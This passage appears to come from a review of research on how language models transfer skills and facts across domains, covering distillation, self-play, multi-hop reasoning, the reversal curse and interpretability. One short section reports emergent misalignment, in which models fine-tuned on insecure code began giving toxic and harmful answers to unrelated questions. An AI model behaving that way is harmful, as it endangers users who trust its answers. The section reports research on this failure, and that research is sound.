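Training had two stages. The first was distillation from Qwen3-32B's games against itself, including the reasoning it wrote before each move. The second was self-play by the smaller model that had learned from those games. A stronger teacher can improve a student whatever the two are working on, so Li and colleagues ran several controls with the same teacher. These were the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning:

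| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the teacher in the new games, with its reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning on problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning in the new games | 62.5 |
| The new games, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The whole procedure raised the average by 19.4 points. Imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems produced 15.3 points, about four-fifths of the gain. Imitating it on the new games instead added 1.7 points, and self-play added the remaining 2.4. The new games raised the average by 1.9 points more than SPIRAL's three games did. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how the teacher reasons, which the student could learn from games or other problems.

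The low score without reasoning also supports this conclusion, but the control is imperfect because it trained the student model to answer immediately, which could itself lower its mathematics score.

The mathematics results are the best evidence that the new games themselves helped. Student models trained on the new games averaged 45.7 on the mathematics tests, compared with 39.6 for SPIRAL's games and 40.6 for the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic to score a hand or a set of resources. The games may therefore have helped because they contained some mathematics in another form. Using more families of games also helped. With the same number of recorded games, the overall average rose from 59.1 with four families to 63.5 with 23.

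The gain from self-play depended on how Li and colleagues calculated the average reward to subtract. With their new method, which drew on results from similar games, self-play on the new games added 2.4 points, compared with 0.2 points with SPIRAL's method.

Results also varied between student models. Imitating the teacher in the new games raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score by 16.8 points, GLM-4-9B's by 10.8 and Mistral-Nemo's by only 4.8. Training on SPIRAL's games lowered Mistral-Nemo's average from 43.1 to 42.7, while training on the non-game problems raised it to 53.7.

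An experiment with another form of distillation may help explain these differences. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, had the student write an answer and the teacher assign a probability to each of its tokens. The training signal for a token was

signal = ln p(teacher) − ln p(student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about 0.69 and the student becomes more likely to produce that token. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved, so the student was learning a way of reasoning rather than a set of answers.

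When the teacher and student came from the same base model, distillation on mathematics problems alone brought the student close to the teacher's level in programming. The effect was much weaker when they came from different base models. Distillation from a teacher that was good at mathematics but worse than its student at science lowered the student's science score, whether the training problems were about mathematics or science. The student had become more like its teacher in general. A rise in one domain after distillation in another may therefore reflect this similarity, and be only weak evidence of a link between the two subjects.

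This could be why the Qwen students gained most from a Qwen teacher in the GameSmith experiments. But the GLM and Mistral models had already been through instruction training, which left less for the teacher to add.

### Gains and losses from mathematics

Reinforcement learning without a teacher avoids this difficulty. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using the same mathematics problems and the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Huan and colleagues then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and medical questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a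 conversation:

| Group of tests | Before | Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that average give 51.0.)

Both methods improved results in mathematics and the average score on other reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions more than halved the average on the remaining tasks, a clear case of negative transfer. It lowered the score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 and the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised the programming score to 40.6. GameSmith's tests all required reasoning or academic knowledge, so they could have missed a similar loss in conversation.

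The difference probably arises because fine-tuning changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning makes some of the text that the model already produces more likely. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards another model's text, including habits of wording that have nothing to do with mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the token probabilities much less. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning most affected words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas fine-tuning also affected many words irrelevant to the task.

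They summarised transfer in an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive value means that the other tasks improved. Reinforcement learning scored 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning, but nearly nine-tenths of that came from one test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. A relative gain looks very large when the starting score is low, and a base model may score 10 on such a test because it does not answer in the expected way. In instruction following, where the base model already did fairly well, reinforcement learning added less than a point.

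Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and again found better transfer after reinforcement learning. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

### Six domains compared

If reinforcement learning on mathematics helps in other domains, the reverse might also be true. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer among six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what code would do without running it). They trained base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time.

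The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved at logic, simulation and table problems mainly after training on problems of the same kind. Even in mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so practice in almost any kind of reasoning could help them use that knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but they inferred the amount of exposure from what is generally known about training data and did not measure it.

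The clearest example of limited transfer comes from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. Two 7-billion-weight models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100 on these puzzles. A person who is good at competition mathematics would probably score higher. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 39.4.

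Training on harder problems in one domain could make transfer to others worse. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems did better at mathematics, scoring 58.4 rather than 52.1 on a competition test. But it scored 73.1 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 82.3 for the model trained on the full range, and its programming score had collapsed partway through training. It also scored lower on one test involving tables, but higher on a harder one.

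Training on all six domains together generally matched or exceeded training on the target domain alone, which shows that the model could learn six kinds of reasoning with little interference between them. The result does not show that mixing is more efficient, because the mixed set had 18,000 examples and each single-domain set had 3,000.

### Training agents in one environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training an agent in one environment usually lowered its performance in others. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text environments: an online shop, household chores, laboratory experiments, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

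Reinforcement learning on household chores raised the success rate in that environment by 47.2 percentage points but lowered it in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. (Another table in the paper gives 10.8% instead of 15.2%.) The main results include 18 tests in an environment not used for training. Success fell in 16 of them and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other two.

Some of the lost skill was recent, since the model could barely use the shop until Liu, Guan and colleagues briefly trained it there. The later training partly undid that improvement. The losses were smaller after training in environments with long descriptions and long chains of actions. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban's abstract grid preserved other skills better than training in the realistic household did. These comparisons cover only four environments, so they are suggestive at best.

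The researchers also tested the effect of longer descriptions directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read during training. After training on household chores with these details, the agent's success rate in the shop was 23.8%, compared with 15.2% without them, but still well below the original 34.4%. The added details seem to have made the training less damaging without producing any positive transfer.

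In June 2026, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, reported much better results from a different task. They trained a model to predict what an environment would return after an agent's action, such as the text a computer terminal would display after a command. Reinforcement learning used terminal examples only, but the model's predictions improved in all four text domains that the team tested:

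| Domain | Before | After training on terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned how environments respond to actions in general, such as how errors spread from one step to the next, which would be substantial transfer. But all four domains used the same format, and another model scored every prediction on the same five criteria, including factual accuracy and realism. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps. Such a quick change looks more like learning what a good prediction should contain than learning how search engines behave, though the model may have done both.

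The results of another experiment are harder to explain by a shared format. The team trained a model on single predictions, in which it took no actions, and then tested it as an agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, rose from 33.3 to 39.6. On a test of calling software functions, which the prediction training had not covered, its score rose from 62.3 to 71.3. When the model predicted in its own reasoning what would happen next in a terminal task, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. Foreseeing the result of a command would help an agent choose one, so this is a plausible case of knowledge from one task being useful in another.

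### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The clearest evidence that language models connect patterns across domains may be an unwanted effect of fine-tuning. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

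In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. The effect also did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. Models could therefore learn to write flawed code without becoming harmful elsewhere, as long as the examples included an acceptable reason for the flaws.

This resembles the example of a network with one half-life rule for both isotopes and drugs. If the models had kept their behaviour as programmers separate from their behaviour in conversation, training on insecure code should have affected only the code they wrote. It also affected their conversation, so something common to both must have changed. One possibility is a general tendency to help or harm the user, which the models apply whatever the subject.

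*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the change as an erosion of safety training, which discourages harmful answers. On that view, the link between domains may have come from safety training rather than from text prediction. In either case, the link is in how the model behaves towards its user, and it does not show that the model can use a fact about chemistry to solve a problem in law.

### Whether training only brings out existing abilities

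One objection to nearly all the gains in these experiments is that further training may teach the model very little and mainly make it use abilities it already had from pretraining. The speed of the improvements supports this. In the GameSmith experiments, about 1,000 game records gave almost the full benefit of imitation. Cheng and colleagues also cite studies in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, or with random or deliberately wrong rewards. Such rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the models must have had the ability already. These methods worked much less well on other families of models.

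Researchers test the objection by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem 2% of the time and reinforcement learning raises this to 50%. The trained model is 25 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the base model already has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The training has made the model succeed more often at something it could already do. If the training had created the ability, the base model would have failed however many attempts it had.

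Yue and others (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not raise scores when models had many attempts, and concluded that it adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability. Cheng and colleagues partly reproduced this pattern. On a difficult mathematics competition, their trained 7-billion-weight model beat its base model with few attempts, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. The trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. Training also let models of both sizes solve a wider range of zebra puzzles.

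The objection therefore seems largely right for mathematics in small models but too strong as a general rule. The test is imperfect because the answers in that competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with many attempts will sometimes be right by luck. The results also depend on how much randomness the researchers allow when the model picks tokens.

If the objection is right about SPIRAL, playing poker taught the model no mathematics, but led it to work through cases more often, which it had already learned to do from its pretraining text. The higher mathematics scores would then be due mostly to pretraining. That would weaken the case for self-play as a source of general reasoning, but it would fit the original claim, which was about what language models learn from predicting text.

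Bringing out an ability the model already had also requires some connection between domains. If a network had one procedure for considering cases in poker and a separate one for mathematics, using the first more would not change the second. It is hard to say how much the two domains share. They could share a general method of reasoning, or only the habit of writing several lines before answering. The DeepSeek model in the SPIRAL experiments already had that habit, and its average rose by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the games added little beyond it.

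In either case, SPIRAL differs from AlphaZero, whose self-play started from random weights, so there were no earlier abilities to bring out. SPIRAL gave the same kind of win-or-lose reward to a network that had already been trained on text about mathematics, and training on games changed its mathematics scores. None of these studies made the direct comparison, which would be to train a language model with random weights on the same three games. Such a model would struggle to start learning, because random text almost never contains a legal move. Even if it learned tic-tac-toe, it would still be unable to interpret a mathematics problem.

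## Behavioural tests of joining separate facts and drawing analogies

Researchers can test whether a model joins separate facts, without training it further, by asking a question that no single fact answers. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born. Swift was born in 1989 and Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, so a model that names Cela has apparently combined a fact about a pop singer with one about literature.

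The model may also have read the answer somewhere, perhaps on a page of trivia about 1989. The training text of a leading model is too large, and usually too secret, for anyone outside the company to rule this out. Evans thinks the Swift answer is probably not memorised but admits that researchers often cannot be sure. To reduce the doubt, researchers teach a model newly invented facts, or rewrite a puzzle in an alphabet that nobody uses, so that the exact answer can't have been in the training text. Some doubt remains, because a model that has read thousands of puzzles of one type may have learned a method that works only for that type.

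### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with code names. One example gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact or mentioned France.

The distances are still enough to identify the city. A distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them. Someone with a globe and a piece of string could find Paris this way, but they would need to see the distances together, whereas each of the model's training examples contained only one.

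The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a random number as its name.
2. They wrote 25,225 examples, most of which gave the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no near neighbour would give the answer away. The researchers also changed each distance at random by up to 200 km, so that the model couldn't match it to a published figure.
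3. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with different code numbers and wordings for each.
4. They asked the models new kinds of question, with none of the distances in the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) and no written reasoning.

The models gave the right name 56% of the time when asked which city a code number stood for. They also answered multiple-choice questions about local food, such as one about City 50337 whose choices included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. When the wrong choices came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. To answer the question about City 50337, the models had to combine the training examples, which contained only distances and directions, with what they knew about French cooking from earlier training.

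When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only very well-known cities in the main experiment. A model would have done well on this test by locating roughly the right region and naming its most famous city. GPT-3.5's predictions of new distances were wrong by 283 km on average, which is consistent with that strategy. GPT-4's error was smaller, at about 180 km, and it also answered the other questions better.

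The instructions also told the models that the numbers stood for real cities. In a harder task without such hints, GPT-3.5 received pairs of numbers that followed one of two hidden rules, such as x − 1 and 3x. It learned to continue the pairs almost perfectly but identified the two rules poorly, though better than chance. In another task, it learned 19 simple functions under code names and could write many of them as computer code. When it had to apply one of these functions to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%.

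Later experiments also found broad effects from narrow training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names. As with insecure code, the change spread to many other subjects, and the model generally behaved as though it were living in that century.

### The reversal curse

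A year before the city experiment, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models failed at a task that looks far easier. They invented facts about fictional people, worded each fact 30 ways, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. One fact was "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time.

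Other facts had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-3 could give the description from the name in 50% of cases, but it never gave the name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Smaller models failed in the same way, and adding other facts in both orders as examples didn't help. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had to recall it from training.

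The loss formula suggests why. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington adjusts a network's weights so that the film becomes more probable after the name. The network never has to predict the name from the film, so training does not reward that ability. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation with training in which a network fills in hidden words. After this training, BERT, an older language model, reached 86.4% on reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name, its accuracy fell to zero. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, still scored close to zero.

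Results on real facts are more encouraging. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones.

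This gap of nine points is much smaller than GPT-4's 46, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Few web pages introduce a film star's mother first, which makes the celebrity questions unusually lopsided. Newer models may also have been trained on more facts in both orders. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on both orders did almost equally well in each direction. GPT-5's score may therefore reflect broader training data more than a new ability to reverse facts. Gemma 3's score on invented facts also suggests this.

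Calderon and colleagues also distinguished facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. They showed each model the start of the original Wikipedia passage and had it complete the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 completed 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of the facts when the questions used other wordings or the reverse order. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

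Written reasoning helps less with reversing newly learned facts than with joining them. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of new facts, then trained it with reinforcement learning to search its own knowledge in writing. It became much better at joining facts, such as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a second set of facts not covered by the reinforcement learning. On pure reversals, the model's best method was to generate possible answers and check each using the fact in the direction it had learned. This raised its score well above chance, but it often misjudged these answers and remained far behind a model with the facts in its prompt.

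Changing the network's design can also help, and Wang and Sun (2026) overcame the reversal curse this way in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* So the failure is not inevitable in neural networks, but predicting the next token does not remove it alone.

### Two facts without written reasoning

Language models have similar trouble with pairs of facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", an imaginary city. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all the separate facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question that required both facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They then tested the models on the same kind of question for the other 243 pairs.

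The models could state each fact separately, and could usually answer a joint question if they first wrote down the intermediate step, that Russ's spouse is Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance unless both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also often succeeded when they had learned only one of the facts in fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, because it had already learned who created Python.

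The city experiment follows the same pattern. The model was fairly good at combining the identity of City 50337, which was new to it, with what it already knew about French food. It was much worse at applying one newly learned function to the result of another. Balesni and colleagues warn that the failure with two new facts may come from the artificial way the models learned them. Real facts appear in many contexts in pretraining data, while each invented fact appeared in a few fixed patterns in the fine-tuning data.

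Tests on real facts avoid this problem but bring back the doubt about the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, dealt with it by leaving out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) uses combinations that nobody has much reason to write about, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Many of the questions join distant subjects, including chemistry, biography and film awards. Accuracy without written reasoning was:

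| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. For the two newer models, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers are unrelated to the answer, but they let the network do more computation before it replies, and they raised Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that its scores include some hidden reasoning. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

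In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle with such questions. His test was to add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76), which gives 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

By September 2026, four steps were possible too. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts and told them to answer immediately. One group of questions starts from a city and finds the inventor whose name its airport bears. The model then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question harder by describing the city less directly:

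| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal and had few questions, but Subramani made up many of them, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers.

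These improvements do not come from written reasoning, because the models did not use any. It is harder to tell whether size explains them, because the newer models also differ in their data, training and design. Subramani suspects the cause is Astra's looped design, which sends information through the same layers of the network more than once. The model can then use a fact retrieved on the first pass to look up another on the second. OpenAI has said that the model is simply more intelligent, which Subramani thinks explains little.

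Smaller experiments suggest that increasing a model's size helps it join facts, but that this takes a lot of computation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models answered one-step questions about birth years with at least 99.1% accuracy. On the simplest two-step version, only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

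The training objective may be part of the difficulty. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions whose intermediate step had not appeared in any two-step training example. In the Swift question, the intermediate step is the year 1989. A standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen then built a new looped design that passes the intermediate step to the second loop as if it were a word. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions were almost perfect. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts. This is direct evidence against the idea that a model must get better at connecting facts as it gets better at predicting text, at least in small networks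 with artificial data.

Written reasoning has been the more dependable remedy. It already worked for invented pairs in 2024, and today's leading models normally reason before they answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares progress with and without written reasoning across 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks. Without it, GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person around three minutes. The length of question that the best models can answer at that rate has doubled roughly every year. With written reasoning, it has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4.

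However, all these questions specify which facts the model must look up. The question about Tesla mentions both an age and an atomic number, so the model only has to retrieve them in the right order. A researcher who hopes to find a surprising link between two fields doesn't know which facts to ask about, so the model would have to connect them without that guidance.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

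In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including grids of numbers with a missing entry and strings of letters. They reported that it matched or beat their human participants on most of them, without training on these tasks.

A typical letter-string problem gives one change and asks for the equivalent change to another string:

a b c d → a b c e
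i j k l → ?

The last letter has moved one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. A model may get this right because it has understood the relation, or because its training text included similar puzzles. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced such puzzles in the 1980s, and many books and papers discuss them. The alphabet is also among the most common sequences in text.

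A shuffled alphabet keeps the relation and takes away the familiar sequence. Suppose the problem states that the letters now come in this order:

q m t a x f k d r w b o z h e u l s c y p j v n g i

The equivalent problem is then:

q m t a → q m t x
r w b o → ?

In this alphabet x follows a, so the last letter has again moved one place along. The letter after o is z, so the answer is r w b z. Someone who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would write r w b p. The puzzle is no harder in principle, but remembering what usually comes after o won't solve it.

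Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) to the original study used shuffled alphabets and also changed the step from one letter to two, which would make the answer r w b h. GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and several GPT models on a range of altered alphabets, including some made of symbols. People did better on average than every model on every type of problem, and by a large margin on the simplest ones. The models usually gave the right letter when asked only for the next one in an altered alphabet, so failure to follow the new order does not by itself explain their errors.

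In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), a reply to Hodel and West and to earlier work by Lewis and Mitchell, Webb and colleagues argue that the models failed because they were bad at counting along a list, not at analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did.

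The reply is persuasive about finding the rule, since a program that counts letters doesn't reveal which letters to count. It defends the original claim less well. If GPT-4 could find the rule but lost track of it in an unfamiliar alphabet, its good scores in the ordinary alphabet depended partly on having seen that alphabet so often. The models' success with single letters is also evidence that they weren't completely unable to follow the new order, though keeping track of several letters at once is harder.

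*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) used easier problems, so that 42 children aged seven to nine could take part alongside 62 adults and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The problems appeared first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet, and finally in a list of symbols such as * and @. The children and adults applied the rules to the new alphabets fairly easily, while the models did much worse on them.

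None of these studies tested the kind of model people use now, which reasons at length and can routinely run code. OpenAI's o1 had already closed most of the performance gap between common and rare versions of simple cipher tasks, and counting along an unfamiliar alphabet is a similar task. Current models would therefore probably do far better on these puzzles, as reasoning models have on the ARC puzzles, but we can't tell from the old scores how much better.

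Even a perfect score on letter-string problems would be only limited evidence that a model can connect distant fields. Both sides of the analogy are rows of letters, and the puzzle presents them together. Whoever first compared an electric circuit with water in pipes had to think of pipes without being shown them.

### Links between distant fields

Recent benchmarks come closer to that problem, although some avoid its hardest part. *XDomainBench* (2026) covers 20 scientific domains and asks questions that combine up to four of them. To keep the combinations realistic, it groups domains whose questions are most similar. A model that does well on it can combine related sciences, which is useful, but the benchmark mostly leaves out distant pairs, which would be more surprising for a model to combine.

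*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) tests search systems on 1,300 queries across 26 fields, built from real citations in which a paper borrowed an idea from another topic. For each query, the system has to find the paper that supplied the idea. Existing systems failed at this, and those designed for scientific literature did worst on average, probably because they look for papers on the same subject, whereas a useful idea from another topic may share hardly any vocabulary with the problem it solves.

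The benchmark tests search tools and would be hard to use fairly on conversational models. One of its examples is the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, a method now common in image generators. The paper took its central idea from the physics of particles spreading out. A language model that proposes this connection today almost certainly encountered it in its training data. Testing with new connections would avoid this problem, but they have no answer key, so someone would have to judge their quality.

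In *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026), that judge was another language model. Three Claude models each proposed connections between fields for 15 problems. The judge rated none of the proposals by Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, as genuinely novel, compared with four by Sonnet 4.6 and eight by Opus 4.7. With GPT-5 as the judge, the numbers were one, six and eight. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, which suggests that larger models are better at proposing novel connections.

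They agreed less about individual proposals. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.42, so although each judge accepted eight of Opus's proposals, they may not have accepted the same eight. Both judges also learned from much the same kind of text as the models they were judging, so they may have found the same things plausible as those models did, and for the same reasons.

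*CrossTrace* (2026) used human experts to help test a model's scientific hypotheses. Its author first rated 30 of them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the six that crossed fields scored lowest, averaging 2.5. Three specialists, in clinical medicine, AI and computational biology, then independently rated 15 hypotheses without knowing the details of how they had been produced. They gave higher ratings, with the five hypotheses that crossed fields averaging 4.27 for usefulness, 3.60 for scientific soundness and 3.13 for novelty.

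The specialists rated the proposals as more than plausible, and as stronger in usefulness than in originality. With only five hypotheses, one unusually good or bad example could change the averages considerably. Each specialist also knew some of the fields better than others, and people more readily accept claims outside their own field. The ratings measure how promising the ideas looked before anyone had tested them in a laboratory.

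## Inspection of the networks' internal workings

The network with one half-life rule and the network with two copies of it give the same answers, but changing a rule inside each would show which is which. Researchers can now run a similar test on real language models by finding a pattern of activity that stands for a concept or a step in a calculation, changing it, and seeing which answers change.

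### Finding and editing features

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept such as Texas. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many activations. Researchers usually look for features rather than study neurons (the network's basic calculating units) individually, because many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They worked in four steps:

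1. They trained a second network to imitate the calculations of Claude's neurons with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment.
2. They read passages of text that activated a feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they traced how features raised or lowered one another's activity on the way to the answer.
4. They returned to Claude itself, suppressed some features or added others, and checked whether the answer changed as the tracing predicted.

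For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

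The fourth step provides the strongest evidence because the changed answer comes from Claude itself. The labels are human guesses, and the tracing describes the second network, which imitates Claude imperfectly.

### One concept of "opposite" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and other features for the language of the prompt then led the model to produce the right word in that language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only ten were among the most influential in all three.

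The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages. When they replaced the smallness features with English features for heat, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. An edit based on English should not have worked in Chinese if Claude had a separate mechanism for each language. However, the synonym edit needed six times the features' normal strength, which pushed the network well outside its usual conditions.

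To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that were active on paragraphs and on their translations:

overlap = features active on both versions / features active on either version

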